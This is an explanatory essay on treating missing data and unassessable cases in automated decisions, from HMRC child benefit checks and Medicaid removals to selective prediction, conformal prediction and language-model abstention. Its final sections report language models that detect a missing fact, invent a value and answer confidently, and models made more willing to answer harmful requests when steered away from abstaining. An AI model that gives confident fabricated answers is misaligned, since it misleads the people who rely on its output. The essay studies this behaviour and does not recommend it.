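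In April the National Audit Office counted 14,156 eligible families by adding the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check to the 8,829 confirmed in other ways. Its press summary mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out the 5,327, although HMRC had stopped their payments too. The best current count is in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). At 27 July, about 14,400 families (roughly 60% of those whose payments were suspended) were eligible and 9,300 (39%) were ineligible, with around 100 enquiries still open.

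### The savings and the second rollout

The exercise did find many incorrect payments. HMRC estimates that the pilot prevented £15 million of them and that the first rollout saved £60 million, though it had assumed £128 million for the first year. It had used the pilot results to forecast savings of £366 million over five years. Marks now expects savings to be lower than the roughly £350 million published in the 2024 Budget.

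HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It put the payroll check back at the start of the process and added sea and rail journeys to the travel data. It also excluded claims for children born after the absence and claims from Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and most receive a much shorter form.

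By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases were ineligible, close to the 49% that the first rollout would have produced with an earlier payroll check. The current share may still change a good deal, because eligible claimants tend to settle their cases first. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% by the end of February.

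### Unanswered letters

Unanswered enquiries are a further explanation for that jump. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that in 5,600 open cases the customer had not responded to calls or letters and so "is deemed to have left the country". According to HMRC's corrected figures, ineligible cases rose from 1,000 to 9,600 over the next two months, while open cases fell from 10,000 to 500. The National Audit Office's outcome figures do not separate people who never replied from people whose evidence HMRC examined and rejected, so "confirmed ineligible" probably combines negative judgments with cases that HMRC could not assess.

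Failing to reply to a letter is some evidence of emigration, because a family that has moved abroad may never see mail sent to its old address, but eligible people ignore letters too. HMRC wrote to Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire with no passport, saying that she had moved to Spain. She told The Detail that she took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive. HMRC restored the payment a week after she got in touch, but if she hadn't, her case would have counted as a correct match.

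The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned around 14% of the pilot's decisions that a claimant was ineligible. These reversals may explain why HMRC's early accounts of the pilot were more favourable than the audited one. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) records HMRC as saying that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance, compared with the National Audit Office's 61%. Adding back a 14% reversal rate would raise the 61% to about 71%. Appeals can correct only the cases of people who bring one, so they probably miss some of the people who never answered HMRC.

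States have also removed people from Medicaid for not responding, on a far larger scale. A federal rule kept people enrolled during the pandemic, and in 2023 states resumed checking whether each person still qualified, a process known as the unwinding. The *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, classes a removal as procedural when the person did not complete the renewal process. The state may have had an old address, or the person may not have understood the form or returned it in time.

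By September 2024, KFF had counted more than 25 million people removed from Medicaid and more than 56 million renewed. Of the removals, 69% were procedural, so about 17 million people lost their health insurance without any finding that they had stopped qualifying. The federal government had expected about 15 million people to lose coverage in total, nearly half of them for procedural reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Halfway through Medicaid purge enrollment is down about 10 million* (2024).

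KFF reports procedural removals as a share of three totals. They were 69% of all removals, which is how often a removal lacked a finding on eligibility. They were about 21% of completed renewals, since states removed 31% of the people whose renewals they completed. This second figure shows how likely an enrolled person was to lose coverage this way. The third total adds pending renewals to completed ones, so the share is smaller.

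KFF compiled the count from state and federal administrative data. Its *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* describes the count as nearly complete, with some cases still pending. The data record why a state removed someone, but not whether that person was eligible. Some people will have ignored the form because they got insurance through a new job. KFF says only that many of those removed for procedural reasons may still have been eligible, and nobody has measured the national share.

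KFF's *Despite increases in Medicaid/CHIP enrollment overall in most states* found that the number of enrolled children fell in 12 states, while the share of children without insurance rose in 2023. Income limits are higher for children than for adults, so some of those children had probably lost coverage they still qualified for. Total enrolment had fallen by only about 13 million by April 2024, partly because some people states had removed came back. However, KFF notes that the total also includes people joining for the first time, so the difference between the number of removals and the fall in enrolment cannot be used to estimate wrongful removals.

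Errors in states' computer systems caused other losses. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that such errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people in Texas, according to KFF Health News. In Tennessee, enrolled people sued the state in 2020, alleging that its system did not reliably check whether they qualified under several disability categories. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had broken federal law and violated the Constitution.

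### When a missing result is informative

Missing data is sometimes informative, so a decision-maker should not always ignore it. Prenatal blood screening looks for chromosomal conditions by analysing fragments of DNA from the placenta in the mother's blood. If the placental share of the DNA is too low, the laboratory cannot give a result. The cause is often harmless, such as a blood sample taken too early in the pregnancy. But a low share is also more common with certain chromosomal conditions, so a test without a result can raise the probability that one is present. Doctors can respond with a detailed ultrasound or a diagnostic test, but they do not tell the patient that the screening was positive.

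In the German retinal study, too, disease was more common among patients without a result. Treating these patients as healthy would ignore useful evidence, but diagnosing all of them with retinopathy would be wrong in more than three-quarters of cases.

An agency that treats a missing record as evidence of a condition needs to know how often the two occur together. It could independently check random samples of people whose record is missing and people whose record is complete. The German researchers could make this comparison because an ophthalmologist had examined everyone, including patients whose photographs had failed. HMRC's pilot used a random sample but treated people who did not reply as ineligible, so non-replies contributed to the success rate that HMRC then used to justify the method.

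The agency would also need to measure the rate under the procedure it intends to use. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report from mid-November 2025 in which HMRC still expected about 64% of the rollout's cases to be ineligible. By then HMRC had moved the payroll check and the Home Office had extended the search period, so the pilot was no longer a good guide.

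An overall rate can hide a group for whom a missing record means very little. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 families under enquiry in Northern Ireland were eligible, so the match was right about only 10% of them. An HMRC director told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for anyone to notice the problem.

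How strong the evidence must be depends on what the agency does with it. Let p be the probability that a flagged family is ineligible, L the loss that the agency avoids by suspending payments now instead of after an enquiry, and H the harm that a suspension does to an eligible family. Suspending first is worthwhile on average only if

p × L > (1 − p) × H

With p at 24%, as in the invented example, H would have to be less than about a third of L to justify a suspension. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so a four-week suspension avoids a loss of about £108, and the harm to an eligible family would have to be worth less than about £34. HMRC can also try to recover overpayments later, which reduces L. Sending a letter while payments continue does much less harm, so 24% could be enough to justify an enquiry.

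## Abstaining when confidence is too low

An agency can compare the risks of approval and denial in the same way for every score a model produces, and send a case to a person when both are too high. This is an example of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when a confidence measure passes a threshold and otherwise abstains.

The method has three parts. A predictor h takes an application x and returns an answer, "eligible" or "ineligible". A confidence function c returns a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A threshold τ then determines the output:

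output = h(x) if c(x) ≥ τ, and ∅ (abstain) otherwise

The usual confidence function is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.06 to eligibility, it answers "ineligible" with a confidence of 0.94.

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system gives a judgment, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, define both as averages over a population. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

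coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(h(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

where Y is the true answer and E is the average. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 applications and gets 40 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%.

If the system abstains on everything, the selective risk is zero divided by zero. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports it as undefined, while *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0. Zero is convenient for drawing a curve, but in a performance report it would make a system that had made no judgments look perfect.

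The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed how a pattern-recognition system's error rate falls as it rejects more inputs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) with the general theory of how much coverage, the share of inputs it answers, a system must give up to reach a target accuracy. They showed that when the labels contain no noise and the set of candidate rules is finite, a system can avoid errors entirely while its coverage approaches 100% as the training sample grows. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the method to deep neural networks in 2017. They used the highest class probability as the confidence measure and chose a threshold that keeps selective risk, the error rate on answered inputs, below a set limit with high probability.

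### Trading coverage for accuracy

Gogulapati trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and cars. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The table gives the results when it answers only on the images where its confidence is highest.

| Coverage | Answers given | Errors | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% | 0 |
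| 90% | 9,000 | 283 | 3.14% | 575 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% | 1,390 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% | 2,335 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 4,300 |

Abstaining on the 1,000 images the network was least confident about prevents 425 errors and withholds 575 correct answers. Abstaining on the next 1,000 prevents 185 errors and withholds 815 correct answers, and abstaining on the 1,000 after that prevents 55 errors and withholds 945 correct answers. Each further batch prevents fewer errors, and someone has to deal with every withheld answer. Eight errors remain at 50% coverage because the network was highly confident in some wrong answers.

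An operator has to choose the threshold using a limited sample of cases with known answers, and a system can do well on a small sample by luck. Suppose the system answers 59 sample cases without an error. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Fewer than 59 cases would not justify that confidence, even with no errors. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs more cases, because some thresholds will do well by chance. Gogulapati allowed for 315 combinations of confidence measure, threshold and sample size, which by the same arithmetic raises the minimum to 171 error-free cases.

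With a sample of 250 images and a 5% limit on selective risk, the network could classify about 71% of the test images. With 1,000 images, it could classify 85% and got about 2% of those wrong. A different confidence measure, based on an image's distance from typical members of its class, could not meet the limit with 250 images, so the system had to abstain on everything. These percentages come from one network trained once, but any operator with few labelled cases faces the same constraint.

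### When to approve, deny or review

The table does not show which row to choose, because that depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that an applicant is eligible, a the cost of a wrongful denial, b the cost of a wrongful approval and r the cost of a review. The expected costs of the three actions are

deny: p × a

approve: (1 − p) × b

review: r

Denial costs less than review when p × a < r, which means p < r/a. Approval costs less than review when (1 − p) × b < r, which means p > 1 − r/b. The cheapest policy is therefore to deny when p is below r/a, approve when p is above 1 − r/b, and review everyone in between.

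With a = 10, b = 5 and r = 1, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.8. For an applicant with p = 0.4, denial has an expected cost of 4 and approval a cost of 3, so review, at a cost of 1, is the best choice. Without reviewers, the agency would deny below b/(a + b), or one third, and approve above that. The expected cost of the better decision is highest at one third, where it is about 3.3, so a review that cost more than this would never be worthwhile.

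Chow's rule is the case where each error has a loss of 1. The system then abstains whenever the larger of p and 1 − p is below 1 − r. Hendrickx and colleagues note that r must be less than 0.5, since random guessing has an average loss of 0.5.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If their mistakes add an average of 0.5 to the cost of each review, r becomes 1.5 and the cut-offs move to 0.15 and 0.7, so fewer people get a review. Methods known as learning to defer also estimate which cases a human would judge better than the model.

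The rule also depends on how heavily the agency weighs a wrongful denial. If it counts mainly its own administrative costs and sets *a* at 2, the lower cut-off rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The system would then automatically refuse applicants with an almost 50% chance of being eligible.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Chow's rule treats p as the true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is not appropriate for scores estimated from data, and they favour setting thresholds from observed rates of true and false positives. Otherwise, the scores need to be calibrated, which for every value of p means

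P(eligible | score = p) = p

Neural networks are often overconfident. On one set of 1,000 images, Gogulapati's network had an average confidence of 98.1% but was right 92.4% of the time. Suppose a benefits model gives a group of applicants a score of 0.05 when 15% of them are eligible. The expected cost of denying each one appears to be 0.5 but is 1.5, so the agency should review them instead. It can correct the model by replacing each score with the share of new cases with that score that prove eligible.

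A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and vice versa. Squaring every confidence figure would leave the risk-coverage table unchanged, because the images would stay in the same order, but would ruin the calibration. Gogulapati also tested two scores that combine several signals. Adding the distance measure left calibration about the same, but the most trusted half of the images contained 34 errors instead of 8. An agency needs good ranking to get a low selective risk at a given coverage, and good calibration to apply the cost rule.

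A perfectly calibrated score may contain no information about the individual applicant. If 6% of all applicants are eligible, a model that gives every applicant a score of 0.06 is perfectly calibrated.

### How a blank application can be denied with confidence

The same thing happens when an application carries no information. The best available estimate is then the base rate, the share of all applicants who are eligible:

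P(eligible | no information) = P(eligible)

With a base rate of 6%, a blank application scores 0.06. This is below the cut-off of 0.1, so the system denies it with an apparent confidence of 94%. The system would send the same blank form to review if half the applicants were eligible, and approve it if 85% were. A threshold on confidence therefore sends blank applications to review only when the base rate falls in the review range.

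A full application can also score 0.06, for instance because it shows an income that very few eligible people have. Denying that application is a negative judgment, while denying the blank form reflects an inability to assess. Because both have the same score, no cut-off can separate them.

The rule's arithmetic is correct. Denying 1,000 blank applications would produce 60 wrongful denials at a total cost of 600, while reviewing them all would cost 1,000. But the rule considers only three actions, and asking applicants to complete the form is not one of them. That might cost 0.1 per applicant, or 100 in total, and could identify most of the 60 eligible people. To choose this option, the agency would need to know that the form was blank.

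Real models may not return the base rate for a blank form. If ineligible people left more blanks in the training data, a blank form will score lower than 0.06. If the training data contained no blank forms, the score could be almost anything.

### Measuring novelty separately

An ordinary classifier learns P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the application, but not P(X), how common such an application is. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore conclude that most such classifiers cannot support novelty rejection, which means abstaining on applications unlike those in the training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) adds that classifiers can be highly confident about arbitrary inputs.

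*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the main proposed measures of novelty on images and found systematic failures in each.

The simplest approach, treating low confidence as a sign of novelty, can fail in both directions. A model trained to distinguish trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. In a test of 14 image models, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, measures based on the models' class scores also accepted more than 60% of novel images on average. Some familiar images were mistaken for novel ones because they contained several objects and the model had low confidence in any one label.

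Distance measures compare a network's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training data, so they can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent. One network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that doesn't require telling cats from dogs. Given an image of a dog and a familiar image, the distance measure rated the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

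Another option is to model P(X) directly and reject inputs with a low probability density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such models on photographs of everyday objects and found that they gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced this to a bias in favour of simple images. A blank page is about as simple as an image can be, so a density model could give it a high likelihood.

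Engineers can also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is novel. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that this works less well as the training data grows, because the models converge on the same answers even for unfamiliar inputs. Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. For example, a network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, a class it already knew.

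Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that using classifiers to detect novelty is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong for an operator who mainly wants to catch gross mismatches. Li, Sha and colleagues gave a system separate scores for novelty and confidence, each with its own threshold, and it performed better than systems with a single score. The gains were clear for inputs very unlike the training data but only marginal for similar ones. Their main measure picks the best pair of thresholds after the fact, so two scores could never do worse than one, and the size of the gain matters more than the fact that there was one. A novelty detector can therefore catch some bad inputs, but when an input passes, that is weak evidence that the model is competent to judge it.

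Separate scores also preserve the reason for abstaining. The system defined in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) loses that reason because it outputs "reject" for both noisy and unfamiliar inputs.

Novelty detection does not fully solve the problem of blank applications either. If the training data contained thousands of blank forms, another one is not novel, and the model will return, with high confidence, whatever rate it learned for them. An input check that counts empty fields is more reliable here than any measure of confidence or novelty.

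### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. It returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The common version works as follows. The operator sets aside calibration cases with known answers and gives each a strangeness score, which measures how badly the case fits its answer. When a new application arrives, the system tries each possible answer in turn and computes the strangeness that the application would have with that answer. It then calculates a p-value (unrelated to the probability p above):

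p-value = (number of calibration cases at least as strange + 1) / (number of calibration cases + 1)

The set includes every answer whose p-value is above ε, the permitted error rate. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and ε is 5%. If only two of the 99 are at least as strange as the new application labelled "eligible", the p-value is 3/100 and the system excludes that answer. *Classification with Reject Option* interprets the possible results like this:

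| p-value for "eligible" | p-value for "ineligible" | Prediction set | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | Ineligible | Negative judgment |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | Eligible, ineligible | Ambiguity rejection |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Empty | Novelty rejection |

When both answers fit an application, the operator cannot choose between them from the evidence. When neither fits, the application is unlike earlier cases of either kind. The operator can therefore abstain in two distinct ways using one procedure.

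However, the distinction depends on a suitable strangeness score. Suppose the score uses only the model's probabilities, and an answer enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.9. An application with a probability of 0.5 for each answer then gets an empty set and looks novel, although it may be an ordinary borderline case. A blank application with a probability of 0.94 for "ineligible" gets that single answer, so the base-rate problem returns. A score based on distance from earlier cases with the same answer, which the paper uses in one experiment, fits the interpretation better but has the weaknesses of other distance measures.

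The 5% error rate also applies to all the sets together, and not to the cases the system decides. An empty set is always wrong, and a set with both answers is always right. If E is an empty set and S a set with a single answer, then

ε = P(E) + P(error | S) × P(S)

and so

P(error | S) = (ε − P(E)) / P(S)

Suppose that 1,000 applications produce 10 empty sets, 490 single answers and 500 sets with both answers. At ε = 5%, the operator should expect about 50 errors. The empty sets account for 10 of them, which leaves about 40 among the 490 single answers, an error rate of about 8.2%. An agency would therefore be wrong to promise 95% accuracy on its automatic decisions, because the guarantee applies to all applications together.

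The overall guarantee protects eligible applicants even less when few applicants are eligible. If 60 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, a limit of 50 errors would allow the system to exclude the right answer for 50 of those 60. Setting a separate error rate for each category fixes this. When the system tests the label "eligible" for an application, it compares the application only with eligible calibration cases. On average, it then excludes "eligible" for no more than 5% of eligible people, or three of the 60. However, more applications will get both answers and need a review.

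The guarantee is looser when an operator calibrates once and then uses the same system on many cases, because the calibration sample may be unlucky. *Classification with Reject Option* corrects for this by subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from ε, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. With 500 cases and δ = 5%, an operator who wants at most 10% of sets to be wrong must set ε at about 4.5%. Some abstention rates may also be unattainable. In one of the paper's tests, no setting gave a single answer for more than about 40% of inputs, so the system had to abstain on the rest.

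*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) gives operators more direct control than earlier work over what they decide automatically. It calibrates one setting for the share of cases the system accepts and another for the error rate among them, then looks for the smallest prediction sets that meet both requirements.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Conformal prediction assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Gogulapati's limits on selective risk require the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one population. Both assumptions fail under distribution shift, when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. This can happen when an agency redesigns its form, a recession changes who applies or a data source stops responding.

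Suppose a system denies applicants who score below 0.1. Of every 1,000 applicants, it denies 500, of whom 15 (3%) are eligible. A fault then deletes some income records and moves another 100 applicants below the cut-off, 40 of whom are eligible. The system now denies 600 people, of whom 55 (about 9%) are eligible. The share of denials that are wrong has roughly tripled, but the scores still indicate high confidence. If the 100 applicants would previously have gone to review, coverage has also risen, which a manager might mistake for an improvement.

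In conformal prediction, the share of empty sets can reveal some problems. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability of an empty set cannot exceed ε, so an operator who sets ε at 5% and keeps getting 12% empty sets has good evidence that something has changed. A low share does not show that nothing has changed, because the fault in the example could produce confident single answers.

The operator can recalibrate with recent cases only if it knows their true answers. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. An agency with the same problem could investigate a random sample of its automatic denials.

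### Error gaps between groups

A selective risk that is low on average can still be high for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On the dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell with more abstention.

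Abstention removes the least confident answers first, so it improves accuracy only if those answers are wrong more often than the rest. In the groups with the lowest accuracy, models made many errors with high confidence. For example, a model that looks for fluid around the lungs may learn to rely on chest tubes, a common treatment for the condition. It can then confidently clear a patient who has fluid but no tube, even though this patient most needs a diagnosis. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

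They found that training a model to do well on its worst group largely removed the problem, but this requires group labels in the training data. Lenders and colleagues instead changed the rule for abstaining. They used US census-style data to predict whether people had high incomes, and had the system decide 80% of cases. When it abstained only on uncertain cases, the false negative rate, the share of high earners it wrongly classed as low earners, differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women, a larger gap than without abstention. Their system also abstains when a prediction looks discriminatory compared with predictions for similar people, and it cut the gap to 20 points. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the ordinary abstaining system and 78% with no abstention. However, it reverses predictions that look both discriminatory and uncertain, so some people get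 a new automatic answer when they arguably need a review.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based methods also overlook small subgroups. Its system abstains only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. This avoids penalising groups for being small, but the system no longer abstains because data are scarce, even though it may then be unable to assess the person.

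Groups can differ in how often they get an answer. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' performance and found that they abstained at similar rates across genders (19–22%). The rate was 15–18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 but 22–29% in Years 9 to 11, and equalizing the rates would require a separate threshold for each age group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets an operator control the rates directly, but assumes that whoever handles the cases where the model abstains does so accurately and fairly.

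Poor calibration within a group can instead deprive its members of a review. Suppose 1,000 applicants score 0.05 and 50 of them are eligible, so the score is calibrated overall. The majority group has 800 of these applicants, of whom 24 (3%) are eligible, and the minority group has 200, of whom 26 (13%) are eligible. If a wrongful denial costs 10 and a review costs 1, the system denies everyone with this score because the expected cost of a denial, calculated from the score, is 0.5. For minority applicants, the true expected cost is 1.3, which is more than the cost of a review.

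Calibrating the scores separately for each group would fix this error, but it would not make all error rates equal across groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that calibration allows only one kind of error rate, such as the false-negative rate, to be equal across groups.

In the UK, a uniform confidence threshold may also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Applicants from groups with sparse credit histories would more often face slower, less consistent manual decisions, which the paper argues could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. To justify the threshold, the lender would have to show that it was a proportionate way to reduce errors and that alternatives such as recalibrating the model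 would not be enough.

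## Language models that must say they cannot assess

A classifier abstains only if engineers give it a threshold or an extra output. A language model writes text, so it can decline to answer in many wordings, and sometimes its reply is unusable. The software that processes the reply has to determine whether the model answered, declined to answer, or produced unusable text.

### Abstention, refusal and malformed output

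Suppose the lender asks a language model whether an applicant's payslips show a steady income. The model might reply that the March payslip is missing, or that it cannot discuss a person's finances. Or the reply might stop mid-sentence because it reached a length limit. If the software records "no" whenever it doesn't find the word "yes", it turns all three replies into negative judgments.

The reply about the missing payslip is an abstention, so the lender can ask for the document. The reply about finances is a refusal, in which the model declines because of a policy, whether or not it could answer, so more documents would not help. The unfinished reply is malformed output, a technical fault, so the lender should retry.

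Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for the difference between abstention and refusal inside three open models. They compared each model's internal activations on answerable and unanswerable questions, extracted the pattern that separated the two, and strengthened it while the model wrote. The models then abstained on 88–93% of trivia questions that they would otherwise have tried to answer. They also strengthened a pattern for refusal. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, a Llama model with the refusal pattern strengthened replied that it couldn't provide information on that. With the abstention pattern strengthened, it replied that there was no record of any such person. A reader would take the second reply as a finding, but it is false because Cleopatra had children with both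 men.

Abstention and refusal are distinct but not independent. When Lim and colleagues weakened the abstention pattern, the models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found a similar overlap between three reasons for withholding an answer. Two are kinds of inability, an ambiguous question and a gap in the model's knowledge, and the third, a conflict with human values, is a matter of policy. A developer who adjusts a model to abstain less often should therefore check again that it refuses harmful requests.

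Researchers count malformed replies in different ways. Lim and colleagues keep them in the total but do not count them as abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) counts a reply as an abstention if a reasoning model reaches its length limit before it finishes reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) leaves both abstentions and failed calls out of the total. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions and returns 700 answers, 200 abstentions and 100 unfinished replies. The abstention rate is 20% by the first method and 30% by the second. The third method measures accuracy on only the 700 answered questions.

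### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation for why language models guess. Most tests of these models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention.

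Suppose two models each know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. The guesser scores 64% and the abstainer 60%, although the guesser has given 36 false answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

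Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the incentive can affect what a model learns. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests use right-or-wrong grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists examples including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the tester sets

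L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, an error that Moon corrects. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The tester can also set the 75% threshold by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. This scoring is Chow's rule with a review cost of 1 − t, where t is the threshold.

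Exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They prefer this to a fixed penalty because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the use. A penalty of 1 point, for example, encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and that threshold would be too low for a question about the weight limit of a lift.

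Judging language models on accuracy alone can discourage developers from reducing errors. In one experiment, four leading models of the time answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model but also lowered accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right.

Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed just its first stage of training should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. More capable models with web search will answer more questions correctly, but they cannot look up an unpublished birthday. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, but that models can avoid false answers by abstaining.

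### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion or leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers created three of the datasets by deleting the background information from maths and science problems.

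The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with famously unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset. Models were usually right when they abstained, so their main error was answering questions when they should have abstained.

Larger models were no better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Training models to reason step by step made them worse. Two such models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The drop also occurred in maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. In some replies, the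 model mentioned the missing information in its reasoning, then made up a value and gave a definite answer.

These results support the incentive argument, because reasoning training mostly rewards correct final answers to solvable problems. They are weaker evidence about current products, because the models tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old. Another language model labeled which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models may come from labeling errors.

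### What training can change

Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that models often detect a missing fact but answer anyway. One of their problems is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is not given. When Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, noted in its reasoning that a fact was missing, it still gave an answer more than 40% of the time.

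The researchers trained the model on the payphone problem alone. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. The other copy was trained, without this instruction, to match the frozen copy's word probabilities. After ten training steps, they tested the trained copy on 744 questions about maths, history and science.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions | Wrongly abstained |
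|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The percentages imply about 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. Training on one problem therefore added about 158 correct abstentions and lost about 12 correct answers, and the model abstained on 11 answerable questions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If one question in 20 were unanswerable, the training would add about 20 correct abstentions per 1,000 questions and lose about 33 correct answers.

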